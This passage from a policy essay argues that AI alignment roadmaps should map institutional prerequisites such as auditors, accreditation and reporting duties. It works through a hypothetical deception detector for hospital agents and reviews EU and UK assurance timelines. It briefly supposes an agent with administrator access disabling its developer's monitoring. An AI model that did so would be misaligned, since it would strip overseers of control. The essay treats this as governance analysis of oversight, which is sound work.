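The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funds alignment research. One part of the project's agenda, *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, aims to turn conceptual problems into "concrete, measurable tasks". In February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 projects and said total funding had reached £27 million (AI Security Institute, 2026). The project's partners include Amazon, Anthropic and the institute's Canadian counterpart, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

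A funder can easily check whether a deception detector has reached its target accuracy. It is harder to check whether engineers feel free to report a bad result or whether a board would act on one. Researchers who need grants therefore have a reason to propose detectors, and a roadmap of fundable projects will contain many of them.

Many institutional goals can be measured. A funder could count the auditors qualified to lead an assessment, or the days between a serious alarm and a decision. The Gujarat trial measured how much a change in auditors' incentives reduced false reports, but it needed a cooperative regulator, hundreds of factories and two years of audits. By contrast, a university team can often test a detector on a downloadable model without anyone's permission. The need for cooperation from the organisations under study may be a larger obstacle to institutional research than the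 difficulty of measurement.

The British government pays for some institutional work. The AI Security Institute has a Societal Resilience Team that develops policy proposals for governments, regulators and other groups outside the AI companies. The institute's main agenda also includes the goal of learning what organisations need to carry out its recommendations on cyber risks. So a funder's preference for measurable results may have more effect on which team does the institutional work than on whether it gets done.

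### Work that belongs to nobody in particular

Institutional prerequisites often involve several organisations. Mengesha points out that regulators, infrastructure operators, AI companies, cloud providers and civil society all have a part in responding to an AI crisis, and none has authority over the rest. A technical team can promise to build a detector by next year, but it can't commit a legislature to funding a regulator.

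This explains why roadmaps omit owners and dates better than it explains why a roadmap would not mention institutions at all. A roadmap can name a condition that its authors have no power to create, as Bowman's checklist did. The Singapore Consensus assigns the improvement of society's resilience to "companies, governments, and other stakeholders", which is accurate but doesn't specify which of them should start.

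A developer also shouldn't be in charge of some prerequisites, such as the outside bodies that judge its safety claims. Bowman said this conflict of interest was why Anthropic could do so little about the shortage. One commenter agreed that the need was urgent but thought Anthropic could do things that would help considerably. Both can be right, because a company can offer an outside body access and agree in advance to accept its judgement without choosing who runs it.

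The same commenter doubted that Anthropic's board would be an independent check, because they expected it to defer to the company's leaders. A roadmap can therefore name who is responsible for a condition without making them likely to fulfil it.

### The case for dividing the work

The best defence of leaving institutions out of technical roadmaps is that different people should do different jobs, as in Byrnes's example of laboratory containment. An interpretability researcher who spent half of every week on audit law would probably do both jobs badly. A plan that covered every technique, statute and training course would also be too long for anyone to follow.

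The AI 2040 project covers alignment and institutions in separate documents. Its alignment roadmap is about what one company should do with limited time. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the main scenario, in which the United States and China agree to control the supply of AI chips. They allow chip companies to sell only to licensed customers, and they send auditors and inspectors to check. Someone who read only the alignment roadmap would underestimate how much of the project is about institutions.

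When the work is divided, somebody has to connect the parts. The designers of a fire alarm don't have to train firefighters, but they should tell the building's owner if the alarm needs a line to the fire station. Likewise, the designers of a deception detector can leave auditing to others, but they know best what an auditor would need to see, how long a check takes, and how many alarms someone will have to investigate. If they leave out this information, a government has to guess what kind of institution to build.

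The Singapore Consensus partly meets this standard. It tells policymakers that scientists need more transparency from frontier developers and better reporting of evidence, which would help scientists study AI risks. But the request has no date and isn't addressed to any particular government.

### When the gap does harm

Research roadmaps omit less about institutions than critics usually claim. Most of the six plans include institutions as research topics, stated limits or assumptions, and much governance work happens elsewhere. But the plans usually don't link a technique to the institution it needs, with someone responsible and a deadline for having that institution ready.

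Leaving institutions out does little harm when developers will adopt a technique anyway because it improves their products. It also matters less while a method is too immature for anyone to know what its users will need. The Singapore Consensus describes the assessment of loss-of-control risks as more prediction than empirical science, so better research on those risks is clearly a priority.

Leaving institutions out of a roadmap does the most harm where a technique already works but the people who should use it don't, because a longer list of techniques won't fix that. The Singapore Consensus calls the science for dealing with sexual abuse images of children and similar material comparatively mature, and sees the main constraints as standards, adoption and safeguards that are hard to remove. For labelling AI-generated content, it considers the largest barrier to be standardisation and building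 the tools into products. It also says that researchers had predicted some prominent incidents of the past year and had known for years how to mitigate them, but that market incentives weren't enough to get those mitigations used.

A gap is also dangerous when the missing institution takes longer to build than the technique, or when the rest of the plan depends on that institution. If the leading company in the AI 2040 roadmap refuses to pause, the safety work planned for the months of the pause has to happen much faster or not at all.

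Funders can make the problem worse by treating a technical roadmap as a complete list of what safety requires. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* calls for more scrutiny of what the field gives up when it pursues particular technical approaches. Funders can't properly weigh that tradeoff if the roadmap omits the alternatives.

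## How to put institutional prerequisites on a roadmap

Funders are less likely to mistake a technical roadmap for a complete plan if the roadmap shows, next to each technique, which institutions must be ready before anyone relies on that technique. Planners in other fields have tools for this. Readiness scales grade how mature a prerequisite is, dependency maps show how long it will take and what it depends on, and conditional commitments delay deployment until it is in place.

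### Readiness scales

NASA researcher Stan Sadin devised a scale for the maturity of technology in 1974. The agency moved to the present nine levels in the 1990s, and industry has widely adopted them. Each level has exit criteria, the evidence a team must produce before it can claim that level. The table groups the levels in NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* and adds an invented equivalent for a deception detector.

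| Levels | What NASA asks for | What a detector might need |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | A published principle, then a proof of concept | A paper on how a model's internal activity differs when it deceives, then a probe that picks up the difference |
| 4–5 | Components that work in a laboratory, then in realistic conditions | Tests on staged lies, then on agents doing simulated office work |
| 6–7 | A prototype that works in an operational environment | A trial on a developer's own agents |
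| 8 | A finished system, fully tested and documented | A release version with known error rates |
| 9 | Success in real missions | A record of catching deception in ordinary use |

A detector could reach level 8 while nobody had the authority to act on its alarms. Energy technologies have a similar problem, and EPRI's *Program on Technology Innovation*, a review of readiness scales by an energy research institute, concludes that technical readiness alone misses many of the factors that affect deployment. The US Department of Energy therefore developed adoption readiness levels to use alongside NASA's scale. Tian, Mees and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial Adoption Readiness Assessment Tool (CARAT)*, set out the procedure:

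1. Define the technology, the part of the supply chain and the period under assessment, ideally three to five years.
2. Record the policies in force and assume that they won't change.
3. Rate 17 kinds of risk as low, medium or high, with reasons. They include cost, market size, workforce, regulation and public opinion.
4. If a single number would help, count the medium and high ratings and look up a score from 1 to 9.

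Workforce risk is low if existing workers need little extra training, medium if training programmes exist but may have to grow, and high if the workforce barely exists. Frontier AI auditing would probably rate high today.

The score falls quickly as high ratings accumulate, because a few unsolved problems can stop a technology from reaching the market. With no medium ratings, one high rating gives a score of 8, three give 5 and five give 1. The score should fall even faster for an alignment technique. Two high ratings give 7, which counts as "high readiness", even if one of them means that nobody can legally run the technique.

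For alignment, it makes more sense to use the lowest grade among the conditions that block deployment. Suppose an assessor grades six such conditions from 0 to 4. Five get a 4, but the authority to stop a release gets a 0. The average is 3.3, which looks good. The lowest grade correctly shows that the deployment isn't ready. Legara and colleagues avoid the problem by giving no overall score in their framework for public institutions.

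### Dependency maps and the longest chain

A readiness grade shows how far an institution has progressed but not when it will be ready. A dependency map adds the timing. For each condition, it records an owner, a lead time, an observable sign of completion and what must be finished before work on it can start.

The easiest way to draw the roadmap is to work backwards from the deployment. The planner asks what must be true on the day someone first relies on the technique, then what each of those conditions needs, and continues until every remaining item could start today. Each item should be marked complete only after an event that an outsider can check. For example, "evaluators have opened the training records" is a better sign of completion than "access agreed", because evaluators may still be waiting for passwords after access is agreed.

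The dates follow from simple arithmetic. If condition *c* has lead time *L*(*c*), its earliest finish is

*F*(*c*) = *L*(*c*) + the latest *F* among the conditions it waits for.

If *c* depends on nothing else, *F*(*c*) equals *L*(*c*). The earliest date for reliance is the largest *F* on the map, which is the end of the longest chain of prerequisites. Project managers call this chain the critical path. The US Government Accountability Office's *Ten Best Practices* recommends identifying it because it determines the earliest completion date and helps managers see which activities need their attention.

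### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer wants hospitals to let its AI agents handle patient records with little supervision, and its main evidence that this is safe comes from a deception detector. Work that can start immediately begins in month 0.

| Condition | Owner | Lead time | Sign of completion | Waits for | Ready in month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
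| Working detector | Research team | 9 months | An outside group reproduces its error rates | Nothing | 9 |
| Access agreements | Developer and evaluators | 4 months | Evaluators have opened the records they need | Nothing | 4 |
| Incident reporting duty | Legislature and agency | 12 months | The agency has handled a test report | Nothing | 12 |
| Auditor accreditation scheme | Standards body | 18 months | The body has published its criteria and can assess applicants | Nothing | 18 |
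| Auditor training | Universities and audit firms | 12 months | The first class has passed a practice audit | Accreditation scheme | 30 |

The hospitals can start relying on the detector at month 30, because accreditation takes 18 months, training takes another 12, and everything else is ready by month 12. If the researchers finish the detector in 4 months instead of 9, the start date is still month 30.

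Starting the training six months earlier, at month 12, would bring reliance forward by six months, to month 24. The trainers would have to work from draft criteria, and their students might have to repeat part of the course when the final version came out. Reliance would still come sooner unless they had to repeat six months or more. Starting at month 6 would bring reliance forward to month 18. Starting before then would not bring it forward any further, because the accreditation scheme takes 18 months.

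The detector has 21 months of slack, meaning it can slip by that long without delaying the end date. GAO warns that unreasonably high slack may mean the schedule is missing a dependency between tasks. That is plausible here, since trainee auditors would probably need a working detector to practise on. With that dependency added, the detector must be ready when training starts at month 18, and its slack falls to nine months.

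The added link also means that faster research can bring reliance forward again once institutional work is no longer the bottleneck. If draft criteria were ready at month 6, training would have to wait for the detector until month 9 and would finish at month 21. Completing the detector in 4 months would then bring reliance forward by 3 months.

The developer should run the detector from month 9 and hold back models that fail. But it has to wait until month 30 before treating a clean result as a reason to give agents more freedom.

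### Starting smaller and sooner

A limited deployment can begin earlier because it has fewer prerequisites. Suppose one hospital lets the agents draft appointment letters, and staff check each letter before it goes out. An existing evaluation organisation stands in for the accredited auditors. The hospital also signs a contract to report every failure, which takes two months to negotiate. This pilot needs only the detector, the access agreements and the contract, so it can start at month 9.

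The detector is now on the longest chain. Finishing it in four months would let the pilot start at month 4, five months sooner, because the access agreements will also be ready then. A research team and a standards body can therefore disagree about what is urgent and both be right, if one is thinking about the pilot and the other about the full rollout.

The pilot can be only as large as its reviewers can handle, but it would produce real cases for auditors to study in training.

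Keeping a deployment small reduces the danger only if the possible harm grows with the number of users. This holds for a system that drafts letters, because a person can catch each mistake. But a single run of an agent with administrator access to its developer's own systems could disable the monitoring, so a pilot of such an agent may need almost every condition that the full deployment needs.

### When lead times are uncertain

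Single numbers make the example look more predictable than any real plan would be. Suppose the legislature has a 70% chance of passing the reporting duty in time for month 12, and that if it fails, the next opportunity would start the duty at month 36. Suppose also that the accreditation scheme is equally likely to take 18 or 24 months. Reliance begins at month 30 only if the duty passes in time and the scheme takes 18 months. If these are independent, the chance of both is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%.

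There is a 30% chance that the reporting duty alone will delay reliance until month 36. A planner who entered the duty's average lead time, about 19 months, would miss this risk and see 11 months of slack.

GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* explains why plans with several parallel chains tend to run late. If two chains each have a 60% chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is 36%, and with three such chains it is 22%. These figures assume that delays are independent, but institutional delays often aren't, because the same election or shortage of specialists can delay several conditions at once. If the chains always ran late together, the chance would stay at 60%. The realistic figure is usually between 60% and the figure for independent delays.

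In an extreme case from early 2011, the delivery milestone for a US Coast Guard ship had 57 chains of work leading into it and was already five days behind schedule. A programme review two months earlier had identified only one risk. Even if each chain had a 99% chance of finishing on time and delays were independent, the milestone would have only a 56% chance of being met on time.

Planners can account for uncertain durations by giving each task an optimistic, a likely and a pessimistic duration, then simulating the schedule many times. According to GAO's *Schedule Risk Analysis with Three-Point Duration Estimates*, this produces a recommended reserve of time but does not show which risks are most likely to cause a delay. For a roadmap with five or ten conditions, it may be enough to ask each condition's owner what would make them a year late, especially since an alignment roadmap has little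 historical data to put into a simulation.

### Conditional commitments

In a conditional commitment, a developer promises not to take a deployment step until a particular institution is ready. In the hospital example, the developer might say, "We will not cite the detector as grounds for unsupervised use until two accredited auditors, neither chosen by us, have repeated its tests on the current model." To be usable, the commitment must also name someone other than the developer to decide whether the condition has been met, list what the developer may do in the meantime, and set a date for reviewing the commitment in case the institution never appears.

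The European Commission tried something similar for legal duties when it proposed tying the start of the AI Act's high-risk rules to the availability of technical standards. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reports that the rules would have applied to stand-alone systems six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, and to AI in regulated products after 12 months. The final law kept only the proposal's deadlines for the rules to take effect.

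The advantage of the proposal was that the rules would have taken effect early if the standards were ready early. But the start date would have been uncertain, and CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, asked for fixed dates instead. Other business groups supported tying the rules to the standards. SME United, which represents small firms, considered this necessary, and two telecoms associations wanted the rules to start a full year after the standards arrived.

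Progress since then suggests that the choice made little practical difference. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies had 23 months to deliver the whole set, but they missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one that August. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, 41 months after the request. The rest were still in development.

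Europe's trigger also created the opposite incentive from the hospital commitment. The developer in the example has to wait if auditors aren't ready, so it has a reason to help them prepare. In Europe, companies could keep selling high-risk systems without the new duties if the standards weren't ready. The Commission estimated that the later start would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million in administrative costs. Some companies would prefer clear standards to a delay, but the trigger gave them no financial reason to hurry. The FRONTIER Act's audit duty has the same weakness because it doesn't begin until the first auditor is licensed.

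It is therefore safer to make permissions conditional and give duties fixed dates. When a duty can't work until a missing institution exists, a simpler duty can apply in the meantime, such as publishing test results in whatever form the company already uses.

### Britain's assurance roadmap

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts institutions at the centre of its plan for assurance, meaning ways to measure, evaluate and communicate whether AI systems are trustworthy. It is mostly about ordinary commercial AI, but it covers many of the conditions that frontier auditing also depends on.

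The government estimated that Britain had over 524 assurance companies and about 12,500 people working in the sector. Existing certifications could show competence, but their quality was hard to judge, and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. The roadmap identifies four barriers: unclear quality, a skills shortage, poor access to information about the systems under review, and too little joint research on new methods.

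To improve quality, the government considered certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes that firms use, and accrediting the firms themselves. It decided to begin with individuals, because it thought the market was too immature for the other two options and few of the necessary standards existed. It also thought it might be too early to set up a regulated professional body. A consortium would first write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills assurers need, and map the information they need. Certification or registration could follow, perhaps starting with auditors.

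This is a partial dependency map. It names an owner for the early work, puts the steps in a sensible order, and explains what must happen before certification. It also includes £11 million for new assurance methods, with applications due to open in spring 2026. But it gives no date for the first certified auditor and no time estimates for most of the steps.

The consortium started in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap came out. It is led by BCS, the professional body for IT. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* announced that the group would run for an initial year, so its first products should arrive by about June 2027, 21 months after the roadmap. The wait before the launch was on the longest chain of prerequisites, so it probably delayed certification by about nine months.

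The consortium's plan is more specific than the original roadmap. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists five strands of work, each with a first-year deliverable. The skills framework, the code of ethics with a registration process, and the information requirements are concrete enough to check, though finishing a skills framework doesn't mean that anyone has acquired the skills. The strands on data standards and on building the profession will produce recommendations, which could appear on time without changing anything.

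Meanwhile, UKAS can continue developing accreditation for organisations that certify how companies manage AI under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. That could help buyers identify well-run companies sooner, although a well-run company may still have an invalid deception test. According to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (techUK, 2026), the trade association techUK leads an advisory group that represents companies building, buying and deploying AI. These companies know what information they can provide, but their influence may be a concern because they also have an interest in how much assurers may demand.

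### Who could ask for a map

When a technique is approaching use, funders could ask applicants for a one-page map stating who would run the technique, what access it needs, how many alarms it raises and which condition they expect to take longest. Examples in the Department of Energy's *Adoption Readiness Levels (ARL) Framework* suggest that this is practical. Teams at Sandia National Laboratories used the scale to prepare better funding applications, and another national laboratory tried it on batteries and expects it to inform its funding priorities. The department chose these success stories itself, and they show that researchers can use such a scale, but not that it speeds up adoption.

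Funders should exempt early theoretical work, because applicants would have to invent the answers.

Journals and conferences have less influence over institutions, but they could ask that any paper presenting a technique as ready for deployment include a short statement of its institutional prerequisites. Reviewers could check the technical parts, such as the access the method needs and the staff time each alarm takes, but not whether a regulator intends to do what the method requires of it.

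A developer's safety framework is the most natural place for a full map, because the developer decides when to deploy. But SB 53 makes framework commitments enforceable in California, so lawyers might cut the map down to promises the developer is sure it can keep. A regulator may therefore have to require a map without penalising every missed estimate. It could reserve penalties for deploying before the conditions for that deployment were met.

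Governments can get several organisations to accept their parts of the roadmap, which a developer can't do. A government office could ask each agency to confirm its entry and publicly report any refusals.

Governments can also set conditions on what they buy. Brundage and colleagues recommend including audit requirements in public procurement, with the strictest for areas such as health and defence, and requiring frontier companies that sell to governments to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. Insurers might then want maps too. The Department of Energy's *Who Should Use ARL?* reports that insurers and investors already use adoption readiness to judge the risks of energy technologies.

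Brundage and colleagues make eight recommendations for next steps and suggest who should carry out each, but they give no dates or order. A roadmap would add both, and some of the order is already implicit in the recommendations. Their proposed safe harbour would protect auditors who follow established best practices, so somebody has to establish those practices first. Their "auditor of auditors" would punish bad work partly by withdrawing accreditation, which it can't do until an accreditation programme exists.

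### Where the methods could go wrong

Numbers on a map can look more certain than they are. Tian and colleagues warn about the "false precision" of a single readiness score and say their method is mainly valuable for showing which barriers matter. The same applies to lead times. In the hospital example, the difference between month 30 and month 33 matters little. The useful result is that auditor training is holding everything up, which remains true even if every estimate is wrong by a third in the same direction. If a modest change in the estimates would put a different condition on the longest chain, the planner should say so and work on both conditions.

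A developer could also fill in every box without building institutions that work. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and a map of institutions is at least as easy to fake. NASA's exit criteria suggest a partial remedy, because the top level requires results from a real mission. A board committee would likewise count as ready only after it had handled a serious finding, or at least a realistic drill. An outside evaluator could plant a convincing alarm and record whether anyone delayed the release. Staff who expect a drill will perform better than usual, so the evaluator shouldn't announce the date. A company could still take the drill more seriously than a real alarm that threatened a large contract.

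Waiting for institutions could become a permanent excuse. Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the AI Act regulates too much, complains that its 2026 amendments were more cosmetic than real. She wanted changes to the requirements for high-risk systems, and writes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that Brussels only bought itself more time. People who want stricter rules can make much the same complaint, since a delay helps only if someone uses it to remove the cause of the delay. A roadmap makes the excuse harder to sustain when it names who is late and what they have finished so far. It can't force them to finish, so duties need fixed dates.

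The excuse can also delay useful AI. If the hospital agents would prevent dangerous mistakes, waiting 30 months also harms patients, and the roadmap should estimate that harm. Serious harm is a good reason to pay for earlier training or run a larger supervised pilot, but it does not make an unverified detector more reliable.

Fast AI progress is the most serious difficulty. Auditors may finish training just as a new kind of model makes the detector useless. Even if the detector still works, they may have to validate it again for each model. If validation takes 90 days and a major model comes out about every 110 days, the figure Gomez and colleagues cite, anyone who waits for validation can rely on the detector for only about 20 days before the next release. In that case, shortening validation matters more than improving the detector's accuracy by a few points.

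Updating the roadmap helps, and GAO recommends revising schedules to reflect actual progress. Planners can also tie conditions to what models can do instead of to calendar dates, so that faster progress brings the deadlines forward. But an earlier deadline doesn't make a legislature act or a training course finish any sooner. If the developer expects that by month 15 it will have more agents than people can supervise, and the auditors won't be ready until month 30, there is a 15-month gap. The developer can decide in month 0 whether to run fewer agents during the gap, keep them on work that people can check, or delay the deployment.
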